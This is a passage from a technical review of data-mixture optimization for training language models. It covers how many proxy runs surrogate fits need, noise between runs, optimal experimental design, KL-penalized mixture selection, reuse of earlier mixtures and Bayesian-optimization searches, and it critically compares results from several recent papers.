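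Ordinary regression theory offers a reason for the pattern. Suppose a linear model with q parameters fits K runs, and each measured loss has random error with standard deviation σ. Averaged over the mixtures in the run set, the variance of the model's predictions is then

σ² × q / K.

With q = m + 1 and K = c(m + 1), the number of domains cancels and the variance is σ²/c. The typical prediction error is therefore σ for c = 1, 0.58σ for c = 3 and 0.45σ for c = 5. Most of the gain comes at small c, as in the measured curves. The log-linear law behaves approximately like a linear model once the fit is close, although it is not linear in its parameters.

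The advice doesn't carry over to every surrogate, because some have many more parameters. A second-order Scheffé polynomial for 17 domains has 153 terms, so three runs per parameter means 459 runs, compared with 54 for the log-linear law. For 24 domains, the polynomial needs 900 runs and the log-linear law 75. The 512 runs in *RegMix* would give 3.3 runs per term of the 17-domain polynomial. Chen and colleagues present their linear rule as correcting the earlier assumption that the number of runs must grow with the square of the number of domains. The rule and the assumption can both be right, since a surrogate with a term for every pair of domains does require that growth.

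The near-zero error at c = 3 is measured against the best mixture found in the same sweep. It shows that going from 3(m + 1) to 5(m + 1) runs brought little improvement, but a better mixture could still lie where the law fits badly. The sweep also used random search to find the best predicted mixture, a method that Chen and colleagues later advise against. All the domains were topics within one web corpus, whereas a fine-tuning set that mixes safety refusals with mathematics may respond less regularly to changes in the mixture. The formula's poor fit would then matter more than the number of runs.

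### The noise floor

Two runs on exactly the same mixture end with slightly different losses, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples differ. If σ is the standard deviation of this variation, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of σ√2. With n runs on each mixture, it shrinks to σ√(2/n). A developer who wants a true difference δ to be at least twice as large as this needs

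n ≥ 8σ² / δ².

*Olmix* measures benchmark performance in bits per byte, where lower is better. If σ is 0.005 bits per byte, a value assumed only for illustration, a developer needs two runs on each mixture to detect a difference of 0.01. One run on each is enough to show a difference of 0.032 clearly, but a difference of 0.002 would take 50 runs on each, or 100 in total. *Olmix* contains comparisons with differences of 0.032 and 0.002. A developer can sensibly treat two design choices that score 0.763 and 0.765 as tied.

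After Chen and colleagues replaced a source of code with a revised version, they recomputed the mixture in two ways, and the two mixtures differed by only 0.21% of the data. They did not train models on the two mixtures, because noise would have dominated any difference in the results.

Fitting a surrogate reduces noise without repeated runs, since every run contributes to every prediction. With three runs per parameter and σ = 0.005, the typical prediction error within the sampled region is 0.003 if the formula is right. One mixture is still worth repeating a few times, because only repeated runs measure σ directly. Without that measurement, a developer can't tell whether a large residual comes from noise or from a formula with the wrong shape.

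Measuring behaviour on a limited number of test prompts adds a second source of noise. If a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a developer tests it on 500 of them, the measured rate has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points. For two models tested on separate sets of 500, the difference has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a gap below about four points could easily be noise. More test prompts reduce this error but not the variation between training runs.

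### Which surrogate suits which number of runs

To compare surrogates, Chen and colleagues trained 128 proxy models on mixtures of the 24 topics. They set ten aside for testing and fitted each surrogate to 25, 50, 75, 100 or all 118 of the rest. An adapted *BIMIX* predicted best with 25 runs. The log-linear law predicted best from 75 runs onwards (3(m + 1) for m = 24) and reached a correlation of 0.80 with 118. Boosted trees fitted poorly even with all 118 runs.

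At 25 runs, the log-linear law has as many parameters as observations, so it reproduces their noise. *BIMIX* does better, although the adapted version has even more parameters, 48 per task. It sums one power-law term per domain and allows only positive coefficients and exponents, so increasing a domain's share can only lower that domain's term. This restriction probably explains why it does better with so few runs. When a formula limits the values its parameters can take, the number of parameters is therefore only a rough guide to how many runs a fit needs.

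These results largely explain why earlier papers disagreed about the best surrogate, since each paper tested its own with a number of runs that suited it. Liu and colleagues compared trees with a plain linear model using 512 runs, which is enough for trees. The comparison of surrogates in *Olmix* stops at 128 runs, so it is not evidence that trees would lose at 512. When Chen and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on the mixtures obtained from each surrogate after 128 runs, the log-linear law's mixture performed best. The law also performed best in a second comparison, which used 64 runs and treated whole data sources, rather than topics, as domains.

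A developer who cares about an average over many tasks can fit one surrogate to the average, or fit one to each task and average the predictions. Chen and colleagues tried both, and also tried one fit each for mathematics, code and general questions. Separate fits for all 52 tasks led to a mixture that scored 0.765, compared with 0.777 for the three group fits and 0.774 for the single fit to the average. Separate fits need no additional training runs, because every model is evaluated on all the tasks anyway, but each uses a noisier measurement.

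Separate fits probably help because a single log-linear law always has its minimum at a corner of the simplex. A fit to the average therefore can't represent a compromise between tasks, but a sum of 52 separate laws can. Likewise, a developer with one overall score for helpfulness and safety can fit the two components separately to keep the information about which data help which component.

### What "regression fit" measures

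The correlations in *Olmix* are hard to compare with one another because Chen and colleagues computed them on different test mixtures. All are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely predicted and observed values follow a straight line. The standard configuration has a correlation of 0.748 in the comparison of sampling centres and 0.983 in the comparison of separate and joint fits, even though its proposed mixture scores 0.765 in both.

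- For the comparison of surrogates, they used ten mixtures from the same random draw as the run set.
- For the comparison of sampling methods, they used 30 mixtures, half of them near the mixture proposed from one kind of run set and half near the mixture proposed from another.
- For the comparison of separate and joint fits, they used 45 mixtures, 15 near each of the three proposals. Here the surrogates presumably predict the average over tasks, because a joint fit predicts nothing else, and averaging removes much of the noise.

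The correlation between predicted and true losses can change a lot with the spread of losses across the test mixtures alone. If the true losses have standard deviation s and the predictions add independent errors with standard deviation e, the correlation is s / √(s² + e²). For e = 0.01, it is 0.98 when s = 0.05 and 0.71 when s = 0.01, although the surrogate is equally accurate in both cases.

Other papers measure fit differently. Liu and colleagues report rank correlations on 256 mixtures that range over much of the simplex, and the R² values from *Aioli* in the previous section were computed on mixtures used in the fit. Comparing a fit of 0.98 in one paper with 0.80 in another therefore gives almost no evidence about which surrogate is better. Tests near the proposed mixture are the most relevant to choosing a mixture, but they are also the hardest to do well on because good mixtures have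 similar losses.

### Where to place the runs

Chen and colleagues varied which mixtures they used for the runs in two ways, keeping the method the same. They first compared dense run sets, in which every mixture contains every domain, with sparse ones, in which they set shares below 5% to zero and rescaled the rest. Sparse sets led to better mixtures when the domains were topics, and dense sets when they were whole sources. The researchers' explanation is that some web topics, such as adult content, are best left out, and a surrogate can learn this only from runs that omit them. Developers had picked the sources by hand, and all of them were useful.

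They then moved the centre of the random draws. Centring on the natural shares gave a score of 0.765, centring on the good mixture found by that first fit gave 0.763, and centring on a deliberately bad mixture gave 0.797. The gap of 0.034 between the good and bad centres is larger than most differences between surrogates or solvers in the study. Developers learn little from runs around bad mixtures about which good mixture is best. The first two scores are nearly equal, which is reassuring for developers who have no previous fit to start from.

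Statisticians have a systematic way to choose such points, called optimal design. It starts from the surrogate and asks which runs would make its predictions most precise, before anyone has trained a model. Mao and Du apply it to data mixtures with Scheffé polynomials. Let f(x) be the list of terms in the polynomial for mixture x, such as the shares and their products. Let Z be the table with one row of terms per run, and let M = ZᵀZ. The variance of the prediction at x is σ² f(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ f(x). I-optimal design minimizes the average of this variance over all possible mixtures, which amounts to minimizing

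I = log tr(M⁻¹ W).

W is the integral of f(x) f(x)ᵀ over the simplex, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Neither M nor W depends on any measured loss, so a developer can work out the whole design in advance.

For two domains and a first-order polynomial, the criterion favors runs at the corners. One run at each corner gives an average prediction variance of 0.67σ². Runs at shares of 25% and 75% give 1.17σ², because the fitted line must extend beyond the data at both ends and a small error in either run changes its slope more. A developer who used these inner points would need 75% more runs for the same precision. If the polynomial also has a pair term, which is zero at both corners, the design needs additional runs at an even split, where that term has its largest effect.

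The same pattern holds for many domains. With 17 domains, there are 17 corners and 136 midpoints of edges, or 153 points, one for each term in the second-order polynomial. Mao and Du didn't want to choose between a first-order and a second-order model in advance, so they minimized the average of the criterion for the two. They searched for designs by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse design early on to avoid getting stuck. In the resulting designs, most shares are 0, and most of the others are close to 0.5 or 1. The random mixtures in *RegMix* instead spread small shares over many domains.

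For 512 runs, random Dirichlet designs had a relative efficiency between 0.07 and 0.08, so their average prediction variance was about 13 times that of the optimized design. Mao and Du used a simulation to test how this affects the ranking of mixtures. They treated the polynomial fitted to all 512 *RegMix* runs as the true loss surface. From it they generated artificial losses at the designed points, with noise of the size seen in the fit, then refitted the polynomial and used it to rank held-out mixtures. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of runs from 160 to 512. Roughly 350 designed runs ranked mixtures as accurately as the 512 random runs, which is about a third fewer. Mao and Du themselves put the reduction at about 25%, which would be 384 runs.

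The saving is modest despite the 13-fold difference in variance, probably because the two calculations cover different mixtures. The criterion averages over the entire simplex, including regions that random draws seldom reach. The ranking test used only the 64 mixtures on which Liu and colleagues had trained large models, and random runs may already predict those well.

The simulation assumes that the fitted surface is correct. Nobody trained models on the 350 designed mixtures, and the artificial losses were generated from a second-order polynomial. If real losses have thresholds or depend on three domains at once, runs at corners and midpoints could miss these effects, because none of them lies in the interior. *Aioli* provides some evidence of a problem at the corners, where runs on a single domain departed from the formula that fitted the other mixtures.

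Corners may be even worse for fine-tuning. A model trained only on safety refusals might refuse everything, and its refusal rate would then be little help in predicting the rate for mixtures with 5% or 10% refusals. Within optimal design, a developer can address this by averaging the criterion only over a limited region, such as safety shares between 2% and 20%, and looking for the best points inside it. Mao and Du recommend building such practical limits into the design. For the log-linear law, the most informative points also depend on the law's coefficients, which a developer doesn't know before the first runs.

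### Why the best predicted mixture disappoints

Training on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss will usually give a higher loss than the surrogate predicted. A prediction can be low because the mixture is good or because the surrogate underestimates its loss, and choosing the lowest prediction selects for both.

Suppose 1,000 mixtures all have a true loss of 2.00, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest prediction will be about 1.968, but a model trained on that mixture will still reach 2.00. With a million mixtures, the lowest prediction drops to about 1.951, so searching more mixtures increases the predicted gain without improving the true loss. In practice the effect is weaker because neighbouring mixtures have similar errors. But errors are largest far from the mixtures used in the training runs, and an exact optimizer can select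 mixtures there.

Chen and colleagues measured this with the log-linear law. The law's average over tasks is convex, so standard software finds its exact minimum. They compared this minimum with the result of a random search and with the exact minimum after adding a penalty:

predicted loss + λ × (p_1 ln(p_1/d_1) + ... + p_m ln(p_m/d_m)).

Here d is a default mixture, for which they used the natural shares. The sum in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is also used for the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, but here it compares two mixtures instead of two models. It is zero at the default and grows as the mixture moves away. For a default of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the mixture (0.4, 0.25, 0.35) has a divergence of 0.06 and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) has 0.39. With λ = 0.05, these add 0.003 and 0.020 to the predicted loss, so the more extreme mixture needs a much larger predicted reduction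 in loss to offset its penalty.

As expected, the exact minimum without a penalty had the best predicted score. But among one-billion-parameter models trained on the proposed mixtures, the one whose mixture used λ = 0.05 scored best, for both topics and sources. Chen and colleagues attribute this to errors in the fit and the transfer from small to large models. Random search did poorly.

The penalty doesn't always help. With *BIMIX* as the surrogate, the penalized minimum scored 0.790, worse than the exact minimum at 0.777 and random search at 0.768. With AutoScale's formula, the exact minimum was best at 0.798, compared with 0.805 with the penalty. The penalty pulls the mixture towards the default, which may not help if the formula already favours balanced mixtures. The default also has to be a reasonable mixture. Natural shares make sense for web text, but the sizes of fine-tuning datasets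 often reflect how easy they were to collect, so a developer might do better using the last mixture that worked as the default.

Averaging the 100 mixtures with the best predicted results, as Liu and colleagues did, serves a similar purpose. A single mixture may rank first because of a prediction error in its favor, but 100 mixtures are less likely to share that error, and their average lies further from the edges of the simplex.

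### Getting more from each run

Recording the loss during a proxy run, as well as at the end, gives the fit several examples per run. *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) records the loss at N + 1 points during each of M runs and trains boosted trees to predict the loss at the next point from the current step, the mixture and the current loss. Each run supplies N examples, so 128 runs with N = 5 supply 640. The only extra work is measuring the loss more often.

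Zhao and colleagues used this surrogate to change the mixture five times while training a one-billion-parameter model. In one version they computed the whole schedule in advance, and in the other they updated it using the large model's observed losses. With 128 proxy runs, the two versions averaged 47.9% and 48.2% over 13 benchmarks. Their *RegMix* baseline, with 512 runs and a fixed mixture, averaged 47.4%. Increasing the proxy runs from 128 to 512 raised each version's average by less than 0.3 points.

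The result doesn't prove that intermediate losses can replace three quarters of the runs. The large model was also trained on a changing mixture, which may be better than any fixed one, and Zhao and colleagues didn't report results for a fixed mixture chosen with the new surrogate. The 640 examples come from only 128 mixtures, and successive losses from one run are closely related, so the examples provide much more information about how a loss changes during training than about how it varies across mixtures.

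Additional information about the domains can also replace training runs. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues approximate the loss of each mixture by combining models that each specialize in one domain, then add this approximation to the regression's inputs.

#### Reusing an earlier mixture

Developers rarely fit a mixture only once, because they keep adding, removing and revising datasets. Chen and colleagues propose keeping the ratios among the unchanged domains fixed and treating those domains as one. Suppose the old mixture is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and a fourth dataset arrives. The developer then has to choose only the split between the old mixture and the new dataset. If the best split is 0.4 for the old mixture and 0.6 for the new dataset, the new mixture is (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6). With fewer shares to choose, the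 fit has fewer parameters and, at three runs per parameter, needs proportionally fewer runs.

They tested the idea on five successive changes, which took the data from 24 domains to 64. They added code in 15 programming languages, added six more sources, revised one source, removed another, and split a collection of scientific documents into 21 topics. The table shows the number of proxy runs over the whole sequence and the improvement in the average benchmark measure over natural shares.

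| Approach | Proxy runs | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| New fit after every change, about 3(m + 1) runs each | 832 | 12.2% |
| New fit after every change, m + 1 runs each | 267 | 10.8% |
| Keep old runs and add new ones | 268 | 11.4% |
| Keep all unchanged ratios | 216 | 11.6% |
| Keep most unchanged ratios | 272 | 12.0% |

Reusing all unchanged ratios took 74% fewer runs than the full procedure and preserved 95% of its gain. Reusing old runs worked less well. Runs done before a dataset was added all have a zero share of it, so they all lie on one face of the new simplex. Runs that include a removed or revised dataset can no longer be used.

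Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss from reuse, assuming that the log-linear law holds. The bound is proportional to the distance between the old ratios and the ones that would now be best, multiplied by a term that grows when old and new domains affect the same tasks. Both factors mattered when the code data was added. The web topic on software development had a large share because it had been the main source of code, and that share was now too large. Recomputing it along with the new shares, the approach in the last row of the table, removed most of the problem. By the same logic, a developer who adds a new set of refusals to a fine-tuning mixture should also recompute the share of any older safety data.

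#### Learning from the properties of the data

An old fit normally becomes useless when the examples within the domains change. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALMIX*, try to avoid this by describing the pool of data as well as the mixture. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model 512 times, each time on 100,000 examples from five domains: code, instruction following, mathematics, knowledge and safety. For each run, they drew a different pool of candidate examples and computed three background variables, or covariates, by averaging over the pool how predictable the text is, how well written it is, and how many uncertain decisions its reasoning contains. They then drew a random mixture and took the training examples from that pool.

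Their surrogate assumes that, for a pool with properties x, the benchmark score equals a baseline plus

θ_1(x) ln p_1 + ... + θ_m(x) ln p_m.

Each θ is the benefit of a proportional increase in one domain's share, and it may depend on the pool. To estimate it, Tang and colleagues predict the score and the log shares from the pool's properties alone, subtract those predictions, and relate the score residuals to the log-share residuals. This removes the effect of pool quality on the score. For a given pool, the best shares are proportional to the positive θs. If the θs are 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1, the mixture is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0). In a second version, they search random mixtures and average the best 100.

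They applied the fit to a pool of 800,000 examples and a seven-billion-parameter model, without new proxy runs. The two versions averaged 61.8 and 62.3 on benchmarks of the kind used in the fit, compared with 60.0 for equal shares. A surrogate without the pool's properties reached 61.3, so most of the gain over equal shares didn't depend on those properties. Equal shares did best on benchmarks not used in the fit, scoring 49.6 against 49.1 and 48.0. The fit did better on a new dataset of long solutions to mathematics and coding problems. With a different four-billion-parameter model, its mixture scored 66.7, compared with 63.8 for equal shares and 64.7 for the best mixture among the 512 runs.

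Under the rule of three runs per parameter, a log-linear law for five domains needs 18 runs, so 512 runs would cover 28 separate fits, each on the actual data. The new dataset has only two domains, so nine runs would be enough for it. Covariates can save runs overall only if a developer expects dozens of new pools and can trust the old fit on all of them.

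## Choosing each run from the results so far

Bayesian optimization picks mixtures one at a time. After each run, the developer refits a surrogate model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every mixture, and uses both to choose the next one. When a developer fixes every mixture in advance, many runs go to mixtures that the first few results would have ruled out. Engineers have long used Bayesian optimization to tune learning rates and batch sizes, because each trial takes a lot of compute and no formula links the setting to the result.

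### One step with two domains

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown losses of all mixtures as correlated normal random variables. Before the first run, the developer needs a prior mean μ₀, which is the loss to expect from any mixture, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the losses of two mixtures p and q. A common kernel is

k(p, q) = s² exp(−‖p − q‖² / (2ℓ²)).

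Here ‖p − q‖ is the straight-line distance between the mixtures, and s is the prior standard deviation of the loss. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the losses of two mixtures become unrelated as the mixtures move apart. The kernel assumes no particular formula for the loss beyond this smoothness.

After some runs with measured losses y, the prediction for a mixture p has the posterior mean and variance

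μ(p) = μ₀ + k(p)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − μ₀)

v(p) = k(p, p) − k(p)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(p).

K contains the covariances among the mixtures already tried, k(p) contains their covariances with p, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise between runs. The mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of each result's difference from it. As in optimal design, the variance depends only on the mixtures chosen for the runs.

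The following numbers are invented. Let x be the share of code and 1 − x the share of instructions, with μ₀ = 2.00, s = 0.1, ℓ = 0.5 and σ = 0.01. In practice, the developer would estimate μ₀, s, ℓ and σ from the runs. Three runs at x = 0, 0.5 and 1 give losses of 2.10, 1.90 and 1.96.

To choose the fourth run, the developer needs an acquisition rule, which turns the prediction and its uncertainty into a single score. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a mixture would beat the lowest loss so far, y*, counting a worse result as zero:

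EI(p) = (y* − μ) Φ(z) + √v φ(z), with z = (y* − μ) / √v.

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. For a few candidates, the formulas give these values:

| Code share x | Predicted loss | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.998 | 0.032 | 0.00001 |
| 0.50 | 1.902 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 0.60 | 1.890 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
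| 0.65 | 1.891 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| 0.70 | 1.895 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 | 1.903 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

The predictions at 0.25 and 0.75 are equally uncertain, but the mixture at 0.25 is so unlikely to beat 1.90 that a run there would be wasted. A developer who looked only at predicted loss would run 0.60. Expected improvement is highest at 0.65, where the predicted loss is about 0.001 higher but more uncertain. Another common rule, the lower confidence bound, picks the mixture with the smallest μ − β√v, which is 0.70 when β = 2.

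Suppose the run at 0.65 gives a loss of 1.88. Refitting moves the prediction there to 1.881, with a standard deviation of 0.009, and the largest expected improvement drops from 0.016 to 0.003. One stopping rule ends the search when the largest expected improvement is smaller than the gain that would justify another run. Since 0.003 is less than a third of the noise, four runs might be enough here. Most of the published searches below instead stop when a fixed budget runs out.

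The developer then has to choose the mixture for the target run. Picking the mixture with the best measured result favours runs that scored well by chance. Picking the one with the best posterior mean averages out some of that noise, because the posterior mean uses all the runs.

### What changes on a simplex

With m domains, only m − 1 shares are free, but dropping one as redundant changes the measured distances between mixtures. If a developer with three domains drops the third share, moving 0.1 of the data from the first domain to the second counts as a distance of 0.14, while moving it from the first to the third counts as 0.10. Using all three shares gives 0.14 in both cases.

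The boundary causes more trouble as the number of domains grows. With 17 domains, two mixtures drawn uniformly from the simplex are typically about 0.32 apart, while a corner is about 1.0 from a typical mixture. Uncertainty is therefore greatest near the corners, and an acquisition rule that rewards uncertainty can use up early runs training models almost entirely on one domain. Developers can prevent this by searching only a prepared pool of reasonable mixtures.

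Distances between raw shares also treat a change from 1% to 2% like a change from 50% to 51%. For safety examples, the first change could matter far more. Log-ratios, such as the logarithm of each share divided by the last one, spread out the small shares, but they become infinite when a share is zero, so the developer has to set a minimum share. *Data Mixture Optimization* (Yen, Siah and colleagues, 2025) tested a compromise, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but not log-ratios. The divergence stays finite at zero and, with two domains, makes the step from 1% to 2% about 17 times as large as the step from 50% to 51%. In the paper's tests, ordinary distance between raw shares generally did better on benchmark accuracy, though the alternatives did better on a few tasks. Most of the paper's mixtures came from well inside the simplex, so the result may not apply to a fine-tuning set in which the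 important share is always small.

### Small and large runs in one surrogate

A Gaussian process can also take model size and training length as inputs. Yen and colleagues multiply three kernels, for the mixture, the number of parameters and the number of training steps. The more strongly results at two model sizes are correlated, the more a small run reduces uncertainty about a large one. If the correlation is 0.8, a noiseless small run reduces the standard deviation of the prediction for a large run on the same mixture to 60% of its previous value. At a correlation of 0.95, it falls to 31%. This multi-fidelity method estimates from the data how well small runs predict large ones, whereas most one-batch methods assume that small and large models rank mixtures in the same order, which a later section examines.

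Yen and colleagues choose the next run's mixture, model size and training length together by maximizing expected improvement divided by compute. At first, a run that uses 50 times as much compute needs 50 times the expected improvement to be chosen. They gradually reduce the exponent on compute, so after about 70 choices the same run needs only 7 times the expected improvement. This pushes the search towards larger models.

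The data came from 472 pretraining runs on random mixtures of five domains, with models from 20 million to one billion parameters. A small neural network fitted to half of the one-billion-parameter runs predicted the GitHub loss of the other half with an R² of 0.66. Adding the runs of 700-million-parameter models raised this to 0.95, and adding all the smaller sizes did not improve it further. With equal computation, 32 runs stopped early gave better predictions than 16 longer ones (R² of 0.82 against 0.69).

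Yen and colleagues fitted a neural network to 422 of the runs, checked it on the other 50, and had the search query this simulator instead of training models. They compared their method with random search at full size and with Hyperband, which stops unpromising runs early but here used only the largest model. Their method found the best configuration 2.6 to 3.3 times faster, measured in computation and averaged over five searches. The simulator always returns the same result for the same mixture, so there was no noise between runs. Its loss surface also has the smoothness of a small neural network, which suits a Gaussian process. The speed-up is therefore good evidence that smaller runs save computation on a surface like this one, but weaker evidence about searches that train real models.

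*ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test that included instruction tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on random mixtures of 17 datasets from Tülu 3, an open fine-tuning recipe that covers mathematics, code, instructions, knowledge and safety. Each run used 200,000 examples. They tried 256 mixtures with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 128 with the 3-billion and 76 with the 7-billion. These 460 runs took 13,119 GPU-hours, and they published the results. For pretraining, they used the stored *RegMix* runs, which also have 17 domains.

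The Gaussian process uses the kernel above, with one length scale for all the domains to avoid overfitting. When the search uses a single model size, it chooses each run by expected improvement. When it can choose among sizes, it picks the run that gives the most information per unit of compute about the best achievable score. On the fine-tuning runs, this multi-size search used almost only the smallest model at first and moved to larger ones later. It found the best mixture for the seven-billion-parameter model after 5,652 minutes of training time, 2.2 times faster than the single-size search and 4.4 times faster than the other methods. On the pretraining runs, the multi-size search used 7.7 units of compute, the single-size search 24 and the best of the other methods 45.

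Every step of these searches looked up a result in a table, so "the best mixture" means the best of the 76 that the researchers had already trained. Running the 76 in random order would find it after 38 or 39 runs on average, and always by the 76th. On the full simplex, no method is guaranteed to find the best mixture. The table also holds only one result for each mixture and model size, so the best of the 76 may rank first partly because of a lucky seed. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the search five times, but they used the same stored scores each time, so the repeats cannot be used to check for this.

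The comparison methods raise another doubt. The version of *RegMix* here is a linear regression on randomly chosen runs, without the boosted trees that gave the original its best results. This regression and the Gaussian process both found better mixtures than the hand-tuned Tülu 3 mixture, but the log-linear law did not. Yet a single linear regression and a single log-linear law both rank mixtures by one weighted sum of the shares, so they should recommend similar mixtures if both are fitted well. The log-linear law may have done worse because its exponential was hard to fit.

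The speed-up over linear regression also depended on the goal. When half-billion-parameter runs were used to choose the mixture for the largest model, the speed-up was 19-fold for the average over all benchmarks, but only about twofold for the benchmarks that Tülu 3's developers had used during development. The mixture with the best average scored near the bottom of the range on HumanEval, a test of code writing. A developer with a firm requirement on one behaviour, such as safe refusals, would need to include that requirement in the search, either as a constraint or through a separate surrogate.

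### Searches that trained new models

In *CLIMB*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose their runs in three rounds. They sorted web text into 21 clusters by meaning, then trained 64 proxy models on random mixtures of the clusters and fitted boosted trees to the results. For the second round, they drew 32 new mixtures at random from those with the best predicted results, trained a proxy model on each and refitted the trees to all 96 runs. A third round added 16 more runs. The trees give no uncertainty estimates, so exploration comes only from the random draw among the top candidates.

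All 112 proxy models were new, and each had 350 million parameters. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture averaged 60.4% on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for *RegMix* and 57.9% for a random mixture. With a 350-million-parameter target, the scores were 54.8%, 53.8% and 52.2%. Diao and colleagues also tried dividing the 112 runs differently. Two rounds in a ratio of 6 to 1 scored 60.05%, compared with 60.41% for their three rounds and 60.14% for four. Doubling the budget to 224 runs raised the score to 61.1%, a larger gain than any division of the 112 runs produced.

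The domains in a mixture can also be kinds of task. In *MixAtlas*, Wen, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained models that read both images and text, and used five task types as domains, such as describing a picture or reading the text in it. They trained 50 half-billion-parameter proxy models and chose each run by an upper confidence bound. This is the counterpart of the lower bound above, for scores where higher is better. They trained 200 proxy models in a separate search over ten kinds of image. For comparison, they gave their version of *RegMix* the same number of proxy models in each search.

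For the five exercises, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 model averaged 50.7 over ten benchmarks with the chosen mixture, compared with 46.5 for *RegMix* and 46.7 for equal shares. With Qwen2.5, the chosen mixture scored 54.3, *RegMix* 52.5 and equal shares 49.8. The method differed from *RegMix* both in how it chose runs and in its surrogate, which was a Gaussian process instead of boosted trees. Trees fitted poorly with 118 runs in *Olmix*, so 50 may be too few for them. Fitting a Gaussian process to 50 random runs would have shown how much the sequential choice contributed.

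The search over kinds of image gave a larger gain with Qwen2, 47.2 against 40.1 for *RegMix*, but these scores need an explanation before anyone relies on them. Wen and colleagues report scores for the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models trained on their image mixture that differ by 0.2 points or less on eight of the ten benchmarks, although the two models differ much more on the exercise mixture.

In *DUET*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) apply Bayesian optimization to fine-tuning when the developer cannot see the test data, as when a company receives only user ratings of encrypted conversations. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 examples from nine domains, first with 50 random mixtures and then with ten more chosen one at a time using the lower confidence bound. Within each domain, they favoured examples that looked useful according to an influence score, which estimates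 each example's effect on the loss. All the runs were new. The feedback was noisy because the model's answers were randomly sampled.

On four test tasks, the mixtures that DUET found did better than equal shares, DoReMi and a data-selection method called LESS. Chen, Lau and colleagues report that DUET generally beat random search too. For three of the tasks, they had removed the matching domain from the training data. Adjusting the shares alone beat equal shares, and using influence scores to select better examples added to the gain. By the rule of three runs per parameter, a log-linear law for nine domains needs 30 runs, so the 50 random runs would already be enough for an ordinary one-batch fit. Chen, Lau and colleagues also prove a bound on the average regret, but for a fixed number of models per mixture, the bound does not shrink to zero however many rounds the search lasts.

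Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, use ByDoRe (Bayesian Domain Reweighting) to learn the shares for 17 domains while training one proxy model with a million parameters. Despite its name, the method does not search over separate runs. A small network takes the current loss on each domain as input and outputs a probability distribution over mixtures. Each training batch follows a mixture drawn from that distribution, and the network is updated to lower the validation loss. One-billion-parameter models newly trained on the resulting shares averaged 48.5% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for *RegMix*, and finding the shares took 0.8% of the computation.

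In a second test, using only code and company emails, ByDoRe scored 38.4%, *RegMix* 33.2% and DoReMi 38.2%. *RegMix* failed on these data, scoring at least 5 points below the other two, but ByDoRe led DoReMi by only 0.2 points. Developers cannot use either ByDoRe or DoReMi to predict what they would lose by choosing a different compromise.

### One batch or many rounds

Most of the gains over *RegMix* were measured on single target runs, with no estimate of how much the scores vary between random seeds. For each gain, the table gives the largest seed standard deviation at which the gain would still be at least twice the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs.

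| Comparison with *RegMix* | Gain in points | Largest seed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIMB, one-billion-parameter target | 1.04 | 0.37 |
| MixAtlas, exercises, Qwen2 | 4.18 | 1.48 |
| MixAtlas, exercises, Qwen2.5 | 1.73 | 0.61 |
| ByDoRe, 17 domains | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Considerable noise in the scores would not erase the first MixAtlas gain, but even a little would erase ByDoRe's. CLIMB is harder to judge. When Diao and colleagues varied the initial or final number of clusters, its score ranged from 59.9% to 60.6% with no clear pattern. If much of that spread is noise, a one-point gain is plausible but uncertain, and the differences of about 0.3 points between ways of dividing the budget are too small to guide the choice between them.

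Choosing runs in sequence is most useful when each run takes a lot of compute and the developer has one fixed goal. Later runs can then test mixtures that might still improve on the best result so far, and the model's uncertainty estimates help the developer decide whether to continue. Those estimates are only as reliable as the kernel and its settings. Yen and colleagues found that their Gaussian process sometimes underestimated its uncertainty, so they shortened its length scales whenever the expected improvement was nearly zero everywhere. The need for this correction makes it risky to use low expected improvement as a stopping rule.

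A developer with enough machines gets results soonest by training on all the mixtures in a single batch. If a fine-tuning run takes six hours and the developer has 60 machines, 60 runs on mixtures chosen in advance finish in six hours. Fifty runs in parallel followed by ten in sequence, as in DUET, take 66 hours. The speed-ups that Yen and colleagues and Chen, Ouyang and colleagues report are in total computation or total training time, so a developer with many machines may not get results any sooner. Rounds of several runs in parallel, as in CLIMB, are a reasonable compromise, and three rounds would take 18 hours.

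A batch is also easier to reuse. If the developer changes the balance between helpfulness and refusals or adds a benchmark, they can fit a new surrogate to runs spread over the simplex. A search for the most helpful mixture places most of its later runs near that mixture, so they give little information about the region where refusals improve. For three or four fine-tuning domains, the log-linear law needs only 12 to 15 runs, so sequential choice can save few. A sensible plan would be to start with that batch and add a few runs near the predicted best mixture, where they also test the fit.

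## Tests of prediction at larger scale and longer training

The target run usually uses a new mixture, and it trains a larger model on more data than the proxy runs did. A surrogate can predict accurately under one of these changes and fail under another. Tests on held-out mixtures at the proxies' size check only the change in mixture. Many tests at larger scale make all three changes at once, so when a prediction is wrong, it is unclear which change caused the error.

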